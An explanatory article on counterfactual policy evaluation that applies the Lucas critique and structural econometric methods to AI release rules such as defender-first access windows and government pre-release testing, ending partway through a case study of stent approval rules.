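# Counterfactual policy evaluation for AI release and deployment decisions

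## The question and its basic concepts

Counterfactual policy evaluation estimates what would have happened, or would happen, under a policy other than the one in force. This outcome is called the counterfactual. Economists developed many of the method's tools to study taxes, job training and schooling. Applied to artificial intelligence, the method compares rules about how long a developer waits before releasing a model, who gets access first, and whether the public can download it.

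On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it would give a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to eleven partner organisations and more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. The model had found thousands of serious security flaws, and Anthropic wanted defenders to repair such flaws before attackers had comparable tools. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Fable 5 is a model of the same class, with safeguards that pass risky requests to a weaker model. This gave defenders a head start, or defender-first window, of about nine weeks. One counterfactual question is what would have changed if the window had lasted six months.

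With more time, defenders might have repaired more software. But the public would have lost four months of use, and rival developers might have released comparable models in the meantime. It is also unclear when the nine weeks ended, because Anthropic kept Mythos 5 for the defenders after June. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5, with some safeguards lifted.

### Decisions, rules and release options

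The question about Mythos concerns a single release decision, covering one developer, one model and one date. A release rule is a standing rule for who gets access to each model it covers, in what form and when. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, outlined a voluntary release rule. Developers would give the federal government access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them, and the director of the National Security Agency would decide which models qualify, using a classified test of cyber capabilities. An earlier draft had 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, so an evaluation could compare the 30-day rule with an alternative that was actually drafted. The administration finalised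 the framework in August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared on 10 September, so outsiders attempting the comparison in early September would have had to guess at the details.

The difference between a decision and a rule matters because people can plan around a rule. A single unexpected delay leaves attackers, customers and rivals little time to adjust, but if people expect a delay for every model, rivals may change when they launch and defenders may change how early they hire. Patterns seen under one regime (the whole set of rules, enforcement practices and expectations in force) can therefore fail to hold under another. Economists call this argument the Lucas critique.

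A rule can specify one of several forms of access. Under withholding, only the developer uses the model. Under hosted access, the model stays on computers that the developer controls, and outsiders send it requests through an application or a programming interface. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats applications and programming interfaces as separate levels and adds a level at which outsiders can also fine-tune the model, or train it further for their own needs. With open weights, anyone can download the numbers that the model learned in training and run the model on their own machines. Staged access is a schedule that admits more users step by step and can end at any of these levels.

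A developer cannot take back open weights, though it can withdraw a model released in other ways, and any evaluation has to account for this difference. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists this among the distinctive properties of open weights, along with the developer's inability to monitor use. A developer that hosts its model can switch it off, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 for a time in June 2026. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that gradual release also lets developers and defenders watch uptake at each step. Part of the value of a staged release rule is therefore the chance to stop after bad news, which an evaluation misses if it compares only final states.

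### The quantity to estimate

An estimand is the quantity that a study sets out to estimate. For a change of release rule it is

W(new rule) − W(old rule)

where W adds up benefits and harms across everyone the rule affects, over a stated period. Written out, W(r) = Σ [B_g(r) − H_g(r)], where r is the rule, B and H are benefits and harms, and the sum runs over groups g such as defenders, ordinary users, rival developers and the victims of attacks. The economist James Heckman (2008), in *Econometric Causality*, calls a comparison of this form a policy relevant treatment effect: the average outcome under one policy regime minus the average outcome under another.

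*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) computes W for four release policies in a model that uses assumed values. At the model's baseline, a defender-first window of 1.72 years, the length that does best in the model, has a normalised welfare of −1.067, compared with −1.112 for open weights with safeguards, −1.459 for permanently controlled access, and −1.955 for weights with minimal restrictions. The window's effect therefore depends on which policy it replaces. Replacing permanently controlled access raises normalised welfare by 0.392, while replacing safeguarded open weights raises it by only 0.045.

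Whether using AI raises or lowers W can depend on whose gains and losses W includes. In *When is using AI the rational choice?*, Lehner and Yeo (2025) describe a hypothetical case in which clinicians use AI to read scans for cancer. The clinicians catch 80 percent of cancers with the AI and 72.5 percent without it, and they also correctly clear more healthy patients. If only the diagnoses and their usual consequences count, the AI raises expected value from 0.18 to 0.40. Lehner and Yeo then add the harm to the clinic when a review concludes that a clinician who missed a cancer with the AI would have caught it without the AI. Such cases make up 1 percent of the total, but a heavy enough penalty for them lowers the clinic's expected value to 0.15, below what it gets without the AI.

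### Why the record holds at most one of the two terms

The standard notation for this problem is potential outcomes. Let Y(1) be the number of breaches a hospital would suffer in a year with early access to a model, and Y(0) the number without it. Both are defined before the hospital gets access. Once it does, only Y(1) can be observed, so nobody can calculate the difference between them.

Whole rules have the same problem. The window in 2026 lasted nine weeks, and some of its consequences appear in patch logs and incident reports, but there is no such evidence for a six-month window because it never happened. An analyst who compares two rules that were never in force, such as a 90-day window and a six-month window, has no observed outcome for either.

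If a developer chose at random which hospitals got early access, the difference between the two groups' average outcomes would estimate the average effect of early access, though not the effect on any one hospital. Actual releases are rarely randomised. Anthropic's partners included Apple, Google and Microsoft, which resemble few other defenders. Anthropic had also made wider access depend on whether it could build sufficient safeguards, so comparing early releases with late ones would partly compare weak safeguards with strong ones. Heckman calls this the selection problem, meaning that the cases found in a given state are usually not representative of what others would experience there.

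Spillovers are a separate problem. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD and a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, and Anthropic says both have been patched. Everyone who installs the patches benefits, whether or not they have access to the model, so comparing organisations with and without access would miss this shared gain. Simple treatment comparisons assume what Heckman calls policy invariance. Part of this assumption is that the way people come to be treated does not change how the treatment affects them. Policy invariance excludes contagion and market-wide effects, which are a large part of what a release rule is meant to produce. A rule that covers everyone at once also leaves no untreated group. Economists who study nationwide policies compare periods instead, but this is difficult for AI because the models change every few months.

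### Three tasks

Heckman sorts policy questions by how far they go beyond what has been observed. The narrowest question is what effect a policy had in the place where it was tried. For example, how many more serious flaws did the Glasswing partners fix between 7 April and 9 June than they would have fixed without Mythos Preview? Answering this requires a credible estimate of what the partners would have fixed without the model, perhaps based on similar companies or the partners' own earlier repair rates. It also requires assuming that nothing else changed the partners' repair rates in the same weeks.

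Applying the estimated effect to a new setting requires further assumptions. The executive order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as possible users of covered models. Even if the partners' repair rates had doubled, a rural hospital with one IT technician might get the same list of flaws and fix almost none of them. The analyst has to assume either that the effect does not depend on how hospitals differ from software companies, or that the data show how it varies with those differences. One obvious difference to measure is the number of staff who can install patches.

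The hardest task is to predict the effects of a rule that nobody has tried, such as a compulsory six-month window for every frontier model. This requires a theory of how people choose in which some quantities stay the same when the rule changes. *Building Bridges Between Structural and Program Evaluation Approaches to Evaluating Policy* (Heckman 2010) gives the example of college attendance. If students weigh the returns to college against its cost, their response to a change in tuition predicts their response to an equally large change in returns, even if returns have never varied. Prices for defenders might be used in the same way as tuition. Anthropic listed Mythos Preview at $25 per million input tokens (the units in which it bills text) and Mythos 5 at $10, so a rise in use after the price cut could help estimate what a subsidy or a more useful model would do. The estimate would be rough,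 because the newer model was also stronger in some cases.

The six-month question about Mythos belongs with these forecasts. Nine weeks of data contain no attacker's behaviour in the fifth month of waiting.

### Structural and reduced-form models

A reduced-form relationship, as the term is now commonly used, links observed variables without modeling the choices behind them. For example, an analyst could plot the number of attacks after each past release against the length of its early-access period, then extend the fitted line to predict attacks under a six-month period. A structural model represents the choices themselves. In a simple version, an attacker strikes when the expected gain exceeds the cost, and a defender keeps patching until further work is no longer worth its cost. These gains and costs depend on who has access to which AI model. The analyst changes the release rule and solves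 for the new choices. The underlying costs and preferences are the structural parameters, and the forecast assumes they stay the same under the new rule.

Attackers' and defenders' best choices depend on each other. Faster patching makes some attacks unprofitable, and with fewer attacks, defenders may reduce their efforts. The solution is an equilibrium, in which no actor can gain by changing only its own choice.

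Release dates show why developers' choices need a separate model. Developers used to choose the date in response to their safeguards and competitors, but under a fixed release window it is set by rule. *Counterfactuals and Policy Analysis in Structural Models* (Balke and Pearl, 1995) gives a method for evaluating this kind of policy, which takes control of a variable that other parts of the system used to influence.

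Heckman favours structural models but concedes much of their mixed history. Their estimates often changed considerably with assumptions about mathematical form, and other researchers found them hard to replicate. Many economists read a 1986 study by Robert LaLonde as proof that such methods could not reproduce the results of a job-training experiment. Heckman replies that models that first passed a check against pre-programme data came close to the experimental result. Reduced-form studies are easier to inspect, but without further assumptions they cover only the policy that was tried. Heckman's compromise, which he credits to the economist Jacob Marschak, is to estimate only as much of the structure as the question requires. To choose between 30 and 90 days, it may be enough to know the net harm or benefit of each extra day, without separate figures for attackers' costs and gains, as long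 as that net figure holds under both rules.

Identification concerns whether the data could determine the answer even if the sample were unlimited. If developers always waited until their safeguards were ready, long waits would coincide with strong safeguards, and analysts could not separate their effects however many release records they had. Estimation is the later step of computing the parameters from a finite sample, with a margin of error.

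Calibration sets a model's parameters using outside sources, such as published estimates, expert judgement or plain assumption. Heckman warns that a value borrowed from elsewhere may not suit the new model. Most of the 2026 models of AI release rely on calibration, often with assumed values, and their policy rankings can change when those values change. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* repeated its comparison at 2,048 combinations of parameter values. Safeguarded open weights came first in 43.6 percent of them, the defender-first window in 31.3 percent, controlled access in 18.3 percent and minimally restricted weights in 6.8 percent. The policy that ranked first at the baseline values did so in fewer than a third of the combinations. These shares depend on the ranges that the author chose and are not probabilities that a policy is best.

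### Why a test score does not give the effect of a release

The executive order uses a capability test to decide which models its framework covers. This is reasonable, but a model's score does not measure the effect of covering it. The following example, in which all figures are invented, compares withholding a model with three ways of releasing it. The model finds 80 of 100 flaws planted in a test program.

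| Release | Breaches added by attackers' use | Breaches prevented by defenders' use | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| To everyone at once; attackers had nothing comparable | 60 | 40 | +20 |
| To everyone at once; attackers already had a substitute | 5 | 40 | −35 |
| To defenders six months early; attackers had nothing comparable | 45 | 65 | −20 |

The score is 80 in every row. The net change depends on what attackers could already do without the model and on how much defenders repair before an attack. A substitute is another model or route that gives attackers a comparable capability.

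The same weights can have different effects when released under different access terms, so a model's test score may not indicate the effect of its release. Anthropic's November 2026 product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3 percent on CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test, and states that the publicly available Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model. The two differ in their safeguards and in who may use them. Anthropic reported that the earlier Fable 5's safeguards stopped all progress on the company's cyber evaluations, although those runs included no attempts to get around the safeguards.

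*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) illustrates the same point with a calibrated game between an attacker and a defender, using elicited capability levels for successive models. When both sides receive each new model together, progress from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model of 2024, to Mythos raises the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34 and barely raises the defender's welfare, from −13.79 to −13.22. If the defender alone gets Mythos first, welfare rises to −9.47 and attack frequency falls to 0.26. In this game, changing the release rule raises the defender's welfare more than six times as much as all the progress between the two models. The result assumes that the attacker stays one full generation behind while only the defender has Mythos, which would not hold if the attacker had a good substitute.

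## Why past patterns fail when the rule changes

The Lucas critique began as an attack on the large economic models of the 1970s, whose users claimed that a government could keep unemployment permanently low by accepting higher inflation. Robert Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, argued that such a model may forecast well for years under one policy and still mispredict the effects of another.

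The idea predates Lucas's 1976 paper. Ragnar Frisch set out its logic in 1938, and Lucas acknowledges that Jacob Marschak had anticipated much of it in 1953. In 1962 Leonid Hurwicz added that a model is structural only with respect to some set of changes. Leeper and Zha (2003), in *Modest policy interventions*, draw from Hurwicz the practical lesson that the fewer assumptions economists make to identify a model, the fewer policy changes it can handle.

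### Lucas's argument

The models that Lucas criticised had the form

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t))

where y is the state of the economy, x holds the variables that policy sets, such as tax rates, and ε holds random shocks. The parameters θ are numbers that economists estimate from past data, for example the share of extra income that households spend. To evaluate a policy, an economist would enter a new path for x, leave F and θ alone, and calculate y.

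Lucas argued that θ summarises decisions by households and firms, which depend on what they expect. A household spends more of a pay rise if it expects the rise to last. These expectations depend in turn on how people think policy is set. If the government adopts a new rule and people understand it, they revise their expectations and then their decisions, so θ changes too. Holding θ fixed means assuming that people still expect the old policy after it has ended.

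Lucas therefore rewrote the model as two equations:

x(t) = G(y(t), λ, η(t))
y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ(λ), ε(t))

Here λ describes the policy rule and η represents disturbances to it. Changing the rule means changing λ, which alters x directly and also alters behaviour through θ(λ). The analyst needs to know how θ varies with λ, but data from a single regime contain only one value of λ.

A model's good forecasts are no evidence that it can predict what would happen under a different rule. Lucas observed that forecasters kept re-estimating their equations, ignored most data from before 1947, and adjusted their models after a run of errors. These habits work well for forecasting the next few quarters because people usually adapt slowly.

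An investment tax credit, which lowers the price of new equipment, illustrates how large the error can be. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated the effects of such credits as if firms expected every tax change to be permanent. But governments wanted to use the credit temporarily, to bring investment forward in a slump. In Lucas's model, the effect of switching the credit on is proportional to

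1 + k + (q − p)(1 − δ)

where k is the annual cost of capital, δ is the rate at which equipment wears out, p is the chance that an existing credit continues next year, and q is the chance that a missing credit appears. Lucas took k = 0.14 and δ = 0.15 from Hall and Jorgenson. For a rare but permanent credit (p near 1, q near 0) the expression is 0.29. For a frequent credit that always ends quickly (p near 0, q near 1) it is 1.99, about seven times as much. If the credit is typically off for five years and on for one, the ratio is about 4.5. These are calculations from a simple model in which firms adjust fully within a year, and Lucas expected slower adjustment to reduce the ratio somewhat.

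### A worked example with release delays

The same problem arises with a release rule. Suppose that when a developer delays a model, its rivals invest in substitutes according to

investment = 2 × current delay + 5 × delay expected next period

with delays in months and investment in arbitrary units. All the numbers are invented. Suppose also that rivals expect the next delay to be r times the current one. Investment is then (2 + 5r) times the current delay.

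At first, each delay is an ad hoc response to a problem with a particular model, and rivals expect no delay next time, so r = 0. An analyst records delays of one, three and six months, which drew 2, 6 and 12 units of investment. A regression line with a slope of 2 fits these data perfectly. The line correctly predicts that the next ad hoc four-month delay will draw 8 units.

The government then adopts a standing rule, and r rises to 0.9. Rivals who face a four-month delay now expect 3.6 months next time. They invest 2 × 4 + 5 × 3.6 = 26 units, more than three times the regression's prediction. The analyst handled the data correctly but could not have estimated the coefficient of 5, even with a thousand more records of ad hoc delays, because rivals had never expected a second delay.

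Data from the standing rule would mislead in the other direction. They give a slope of 6.5, which predicts that rivals would invest 26 units in response to an isolated four-month delay, when they would invest only 8. The slope also doesn't show by itself what rivals care about, since it would be the same if they ignored the future and invested 6.5 units for each month of current delay. An analyst who has data from both regimes, and knows r in each, can tell whether rivals respond to expected delays or only to the current one. The slope rises by 4.5 when r rises by 0.9, so the coefficient on the expected delay must be 4.5/0.9 = 5.

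### Invariance and the definition of a rule

In the example, 2 and 5 are structural parameters and the slope is a reduced-form relationship. The forecast of 26 is correct because 2 and 5 are invariant to the rule change, meaning they keep the same values after it. A parameter can be invariant to one change but not to another. If the government also subsidised rivals' computing costs, the same expected delay might justify more investment, and the 5 would change. A close fit to past data cannot establish invariance, as the regression line with a slope of 2 shows. The analyst has to argue, for each parameter, that the change would not alter the underlying costs and preferences.

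A rule is defined partly by the length of its delay and partly by what people have heard about it and whether they believe it, because they respond to all of these. Lucas thought economists had some hope of predicting responses to a rule that the government had announced and people understood. If a government instead makes a series of unexplained decisions, he argued, people work out the new policy gradually and unpredictably. He concluded that policymakers who want to forecast how citizens will respond must explain the policy to them. The White House's testing framework did not meet this condition while its details were unpublished.

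If rivals see only a 50 percent chance that the standing rule will survive until the next release, and expect no delay otherwise, their expected delay falls from 3.6 months to 1.8. A four-month delay then draws 17 units. The same written rule could therefore draw 8, 17 or 26 units, depending on whether rivals dismiss it, doubt it or believe it.

How long people expect a rule to last can make their response larger or smaller. A tax credit has a larger effect when firms expect it to end soon, because they hurry to use it. A release delay has a smaller effect on rivals when they expect no further delays, because a substitute is worth little once the original is available. Analysts therefore have to work out what each group would do in the time it expects to have, rather than apply one standard correction for temporary rules.

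### When a change is too small to alter expectations

Central banks regularly adjust interest rates without convincing people that the policy rule has changed. Leeper and Zha argue that economists can forecast the effects of such modest interventions from past patterns. In their model, the money supply follows one of two rules, with average growth of 3.04 or 13.08 percent a year. People see how fast money grows but not which rule is in force, and they update their beliefs as evidence arrives. An intervention has a direct effect, which past patterns capture, and a further effect if it changes people's beliefs about the rule.

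Leeper and Zha simulated two interventions of the same total size. One added two-thirds of a standard deviation of the usual monthly policy shock every month for four years. The other added eight standard deviations a month for only the first four months. The table gives the effects on output after four years, in standard deviations of the usual direct effect.

| Intervention | Direct effect | Effect of changed beliefs |
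|---|---|---|
| Small push every month for four years | +3.45 | −3.50 |
| Large push for four months | +0.22 | −0.17 |

Under the long, small push, people's confidence that the low-growth rule was in force fell from 98 percent to 4 percent. A forecaster who relied on past patterns would have predicted much higher output, but in the model the change in beliefs cancelled the whole gain. The large, short push also changed people's beliefs, but they changed back when it stopped, so a push's duration added more to the forecast error than its size did.

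Leeper and Zha propose a modesty statistic, which divides the direct effect of an intervention by the usual size of such effects. A value near 2 or above suggests that past patterns may fail. By this standard, many of the interventions that the US Federal Reserve routinely considers are modest. The statistic can raise false alarms. For the short push, it was 5.34 for prices, although changed beliefs barely affected prices. The effect of beliefs also depends on what other rules people think are possible. When Leeper and Zha set the two rules closer together, at 6.4 and 9.4 percent, the long push changed output through beliefs by only −0.06.

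This reply could apply to a developer that holds one model back for an extra two weeks. It is little help with a compulsory window for every frontier model, which resembles the long push because each delay may be short, but the delays recur and the government wants everyone to notice them. The modesty statistic also requires a long record of ordinary variation, whereas release delays are few and each involves a different model.

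Leeper and Zha also object to Lucas's own examples, in which a rule changes once and for all. People in those examples think a change is impossible until it happens and permanent afterwards. Real rivals know that governments introduce and repeal rules. Even during the ad hoc period, they may see some chance of a standing rule. If so, r was never quite zero, and the old data faintly reflect the coefficient of 5.

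### Learning from announcements

An analyst can sometimes forecast the response to a new rule without modelling why people respond. Suppose records from the ad hoc period show that rivals invest 2 units per month of delay when a developer unexpectedly delays its current model, and 5 units per month when it unexpectedly announces that its next model will be late. Under the standing rule, rivals facing a four-month delay expect the next model to be 3.6 months late. Adding the two responses gives a forecast of 2 × 4 + 5 × 3.6 = 26 units, which is correct.

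McKay and Wolf (2023), in *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, prove that this works in a broad class of economic models. Let x and z be the paths that outcomes and the policy instrument follow after some event under the old rule. Let Θx and Θz be the measured effects on them of a set of policy surprises ν, including news about policy at every future date. If the new rule requires Ax·x + Az·z = 0, the analyst solves

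Ax(x + Θx·ν) + Az(z + Θz·ν) = 0

for ν. The solution is a combination of surprises, all revealed at the start, that makes policy follow the new rule immediately and makes people expect it to do so later. People in these models care about the expected path of policy and are indifferent to whether a rule or a set of surprises produced it. They therefore respond to the combination exactly as they would to the new rule.

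The result depends on the timing of the surprises. An older method, by Christopher Sims and Tao Zha, keeps policy on the new path by using a fresh surprise in each period. In the example, an unexpected delay of 4 months and then one of 3.6 months lead to 8 and 7.2 units of investment. If rivals understood the rule, investment would be 26 and 23.4 units.

Few real datasets contain news about policy at every future date. McKay and Wolf had two measured series of US interest-rate surprises, one brief and one more gradual, and looked for the combination that came closest to each new rule. They tested five rules for responding to a shock to investment technology and could approximate all of them well except a fixed interest rate.

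Even a well-measured surprise may give a misleading response. If developers tend to delay a model just before regulators tighten the rules anyway, the measured response to the delay will include the response to the tightening. *Control VAR* (2025) separates the later policy changes that a surprise causes from those it only predicts. Martin Beraja has proposed a related method that needs less evidence about policy news but makes stronger assumptions about the rest of the economy. *A Note on the Identification Step* (2026) shows that the step Beraja's method depends on can fail, and provides a test that analysts can run before attempting any counterfactual.

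Release rules don't fit several of McKay and Wolf's assumptions well. Their method is linear, so doubling a delay doubles the predicted response, but a rival might ignore a two-week delay and start a major training run in response to a six-month one. The method also suits rules that change how policy responds to events while leaving the average unchanged. McKay and Wolf warn against using it for a new inflation target, and introducing a six-month delay where there was none would similarly change the average. The method would better suit a rule that lengthened delays for the most dangerous models and shortened them for others.

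The classified test in the White House's order creates another difficulty, because McKay and Wolf exclude cases in which a policy reveals something the policymaker knows and the public does not. An attacker who learns that the order's framework covers a model also learns that the model did well on the test, and may try harder to obtain it. The attacker is then responding to the test result as well as to the delay.

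### Choosing a policy with uncertain estimates

An analyst who deals correctly with expectations still has to estimate the responses from limited data. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (Kitagawa and Martinalli, 2026) studies how a central bank should choose a path for interest rates under this limitation. The bank can either surprise the public in each period or announce its path at the start. The Lucas critique is a bigger problem for the first approach, because people who keep being surprised in the same direction will eventually stop expecting the old rule. In the paper's application to the United States at the beginning of 2006, the bank would have needed large surprises for several quarters in a row, and it is hard to believe that the public would have stayed surprised.

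The usual practice is to take the best estimate of each response and choose the policy that would be ideal if those estimates were exactly right. Kitagawa and Martinalli compare this with a Bayesian approach, which chooses the policy with the lowest expected loss across all plausible values. In simulations based on US monetary data, the Bayesian approach did better for 95.1 to 99.9 percent of the parameter values they tried. They calculated regret, the extra loss compared with a policymaker who knew the true values. The median regret from using best estimates was almost eight times the Bayesian figure with surprises, and three times with announcements.

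In the 2006 application, the path based on best estimates changed shape and direction when the bank switched from surprises to an announcement, while the Bayesian path called for higher rates followed by some easing in both cases. For a release rule, the equivalent mistake would be to choose the length of a delay as if the coefficient were known to be exactly 5, when 2 and 8 fitted the data almost as well.

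### How large the shifts are in practice

Economists searching past data for the parameter shifts that Lucas predicted have often found only small ones, as Neil Ericsson and John Irons argued in 1995. Other critics accept that forecasting models sometimes break down but blame unexpected shifts in averages, which can happen without any change in how people form expectations.

These results are a good reason not to assume every new rule will overturn past patterns of behaviour, but they are weaker evidence about a rule unlike any before it. Tests can use only the policy changes that governments have made, and if people barely noticed those changes, Lucas's theory predicts small shifts in behaviour. It also predicts small shifts when the old and new rules are similar, as Leeper and Zha found with their closer pair of rules.

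Parameters described as structural can also shift when policy changes. *DSGE models and the Lucas critique*, by Hurtado, examines dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models, which represent a whole economy of households and firms that plan ahead. In principle, their parameters should stay fixed when policy changes, but the estimates can shift if the model omits something important. Hurtado found drift in most of the estimated parameters.

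Simulated economies allow a cleaner test because the researcher knows the true model. In *DSGE as a Structured World Model*, Xu (2026) trained a linear model and four neural networks to predict the next state of several such economies. Under the rule that produced the training data, their errors were between about 0.004 and 0.08, scaled by each variable's normal variation. Xu then changed the policy rule. The table gives the range of errors across the five learned models, first after training on data from the old rule alone and then after training on the same amount of data from a variety of rules and shocks.

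| Policy change | Trained on the old rule | Trained on varied rules |
|---|---|---|
| Lower cost of starting a firm | 12.9–18.9 | 0.03–0.72 |
| New carbon tax | 4.6–6.9 | 0.09–0.31 |
| More generous unemployment benefit | 3.3–5.7 | 0.02–0.36 |
| Higher and more persistent government spending | 0.69–2.91 | 0.02–0.30 |
| Stronger fiscal response to public debt | 0.25–0.28 | 0.03–0.27 |
| Stronger interest-rate response to inflation | 0.19–0.21 | 0.06–0.14 |

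The largest errors came where the new rule moved the economy outside its old range. For instance, a lower start-up cost raised the number of firms from about 8.7 to 12.4. In the last two rows, the new rule made the economy steadier, so it stayed within conditions the training data covered. Households and firms in those economies also adapted to the new rule, yet errors stayed below 0.3. The errors in the other rows may therefore come more from extrapolating to unfamiliar conditions than from changed expectations. A six-month window resembles the high-error cases because it would take defenders and rivals well beyond any delay in the record.

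The low errors in the right-hand column do not show that a neural network can forecast the effects of a new rule, because Xu's varied training data covered the kinds of policy change in the test. Xu could generate those data only by solving the true model under each rule. Nobody has a true model of attackers or rival developers, and Xu warns that data from a wrong model can be confidently wrong. The test also required predictions only one period ahead and supplied the next period's shock. Simplifying the true model was also risky. After very large shocks, a linear version had an error of about 0.80, compared with 0.37 for a basic neural network. This is another reason to be careful when using McKay and Wolf's linear method for large changes.

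### When AI changes the parameters themselves

All these methods rely on something staying fixed. In a footnote, Lucas mentions technological change as an exception, since it can shift what firms are able to produce regardless of what the government does. For most economic policies, this happens slowly enough to ignore for a few years. But evaluations of release rules treat the costs of finding a software flaw, writing a patch or training a rival model as structural parameters, and AI could change these costs quickly.

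Suppose that training becomes cheaper within a year and the coefficients in the delay example rise from 2 and 5 to 3 and 7.5, regardless of the rule. A four-month delay under the standing rule now leads to 39 units of investment. An analyst who understood rivals' expectations correctly but used last year's coefficients would have predicted 26. Comparing investment before and after the rule would also mislead. Investment rose from 8 to 39, an increase of 31, but it would have risen to 12 without the rule, so the rule's effect is 27.

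*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) simulates, largely with assumed values, which taxes can reach the profits that AI owners earn from their market power. It fixes those profits at about an eighth of output, although Wossnig thinks they are more likely to grow as AI firms gain pricing power and AI takes over whole jobs. If they instead grow with automation in the simulation, they reach a quarter of output, or close to half in an extreme case. Foreign owners then end up with nearly all of the country's capital, rather than about 70 percent. The same taxes still reach the profits but raise far more revenue.

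Wossnig's policy conclusion held despite a large change in a supposedly fixed parameter, although the amounts changed. Conclusions about release rules may be less robust, because in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* the best policy often changed with the parameter values. Comparing two rules at the same date removes drift that affects both equally, but not drift in how strongly people respond to a delay, as happened when the value went from 5 to 7.5.

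Predictions of a policy's effects are more reliable over a shorter horizon. Lucas discusses a model by Thomas Cooley and Edward Prescott in which parameters drift randomly from one period to the next. Forecasts for the next few periods can still be accurate, but uncertainty about a policy's long-run effects grows without limit. By the same reasoning, an analyst might defend an estimate of what a 90-day window would do this year but not of what it would do in five years. Re-estimating often also helps, although each new estimate then rests on less data.

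A release rule also partly controls access to the technology that is changing the parameters. For example, an attacker's cost of finding a flaw depends on which models the attacker can use. An analyst can instead assume that the relationship between this cost and the attacker's best available model stays fixed. But to estimate that relationship for the next generation of models, the analyst would have to extrapolate from attackers who had only weaker ones.

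## Estimating and testing a structural model of an approval rule

Most models of AI release use assumed parameter values. Economists have estimated the parameters from data for some other products whose sale a regulator can delay. Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, did this for coronary stents, the small mesh tubes that cardiologists insert into narrowed arteries. They asked how much testing a regulator should require before a new stent goes on sale. Doctors learn more about a stent when it is tested more, but testing delays the stent and raises the manufacturer's costs, so some stents never reach patients. A rule that delays AI models for testing involves a similar trade-off.

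### Two rules for the same product

In the United States, a manufacturer has to show the Food and Drug Administration that a stent is safe and effective, which usually takes a large randomised trial. In the European Union during the study period, 2004 to 2013, manufacturers went to private certification bodies, which checked safety and performance and accepted smaller trials. Among stents with published trials, the median stent entering the US market had gone through 28 months of trials with 1,313 patients, compared with 19 months and 280 patients in Europe. European doctors could choose from 39 stents in an average month and US doctors from 11. Stents that reached both markets arrived in the United States an average of ten months later than in Europe, and the more advanced drug-coated stents 17 months later.

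Grennan and Town argue that American and European approval rules differ because of political history. Congress passed its law in 1976, after a contraceptive device had injured several thousand women, while European governments in 1993 wanted to avoid slow and duplicated approvals. If regulators had instead chosen strict rules where stents were riskier, a comparison would mix the effect of the rule with the effect of the risk.

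The main data come from a survey that recorded the monthly price and quantity of each stent at 372 US and 416 European hospitals. It also recorded how many patients had the diagnostic scan that precedes a stent, and therefore how many could have received one. Grennan and Town collected the trial results by hand.

They estimated the model on the European hospitals alone. Some stents on sale in Europe, but not all, were going through the larger US trials at the same time, so European doctors kept receiving new evidence about those stents under a single set of rules.

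Over their first two years on sale in Europe, stents that were in US trials grew about 2.7-fold in use relative to the number of patients who got no stent, while stents outside the trials grew only about 1.6-fold. The standard deviation of log use across stents fell from 0.89 to 0.39 for those in trials and from 0.99 to 0.84 for the others. The pattern for stents in trials is what we would expect if doctors started out unsure how good each stent was, disliked the risk, and gradually learned.

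The contrast between the two groups is noisy. The difference in growth is 0.56 on the log scale, with a standard error of 0.34, and neither it nor the difference in spread is statistically significant at the 5 percent level. Other evidence supports the learning explanation. Artery-opening balloons face similar rules in both regions, and their use showed no sign of learning. The European share of a stent called CoStar fell sharply when a large trial found that it worked less well than existing stents.

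### How doctors learn and choose

In the model, each new stent has a true quality that nobody knows at first. Doctors begin with a belief about it and update the belief as results arrive. After T months of a US-style trial, the variance of the belief is

σ²(T) = 1 / (1/σ_Q² + 1/σ_EU² + T/σ_C²)

where σ_Q is the spread of true quality among new stents, 1/σ_EU² is the information from European testing, and 1/σ_C² is the information from one month of a US trial. The estimates are about 0.31 for σ_Q, 18.79 for the European tests and 1.61 for each trial month. European testing is therefore worth almost 12 months of a US trial. It cuts doctors' uncertainty from 0.31 to 0.19. Another 12 months of trials would cut it to 0.14, and 18 months beyond that only to 0.11.

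Doctors learned nothing measurable from ordinary use of the stents (the estimate is 0.00 per month, with a standard error of 0.23). Nobody was systematically collecting data that linked each stent to the patient's later outcome.

For each patient, the doctor picks the stent with the highest value of

expected quality − (ρ/2)σ² − θ × price + hospital's taste + patient's fit

where ρ measures dislike of risk and θ measures sensitivity to price. A trial can move expected quality up or down, but it always lowers σ², so on average it increases use. Price matters little. A change of $316, about a quarter of the average price of a drug-coated stent, shifts a stent's value by 0.03, while tastes typically vary between hospitals by nearly 0.2.

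Each part of the model needs its own source of variation in the data:

| Part of the model | Variation that identifies it |
|---|---|
| Learning from trials | How fast the spread in use narrows for stents in US trials |
| Learning from ordinary use | The same narrowing for stents outside the trials |
| Dislike of risk | How much average use rises as uncertainty falls |
| Sensitivity to price | Price changes carried over from old long-term contracts |
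| Switching between stents | Growth in the number of stents on offer |
| Differences between hospitals | How often a hospital uses none of a given stent |

To predict what longer trials would do for all stents, Grennan and Town have to assume that doctors would have learned just as quickly about the untested stents if their manufacturers had run the trials. They cannot fully test this assumption with their data, but the two groups had a similar spread in use at launch, which suggests there was about as much to learn about each. The quality estimates are also consistent with clinical trial results, in which stents with higher estimated quality tended to need fewer repeat procedures.

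### How manufacturers decide whether to enter

A manufacturer runs a trial if it expects the stent's lifetime profits to exceed the trial's cost. Those profits depend on which rivals also enter, and the rivals face the same decision. Solving the full ten-year game was at or beyond the limits of available methods, so Grennan and Town calculated two simpler cases.

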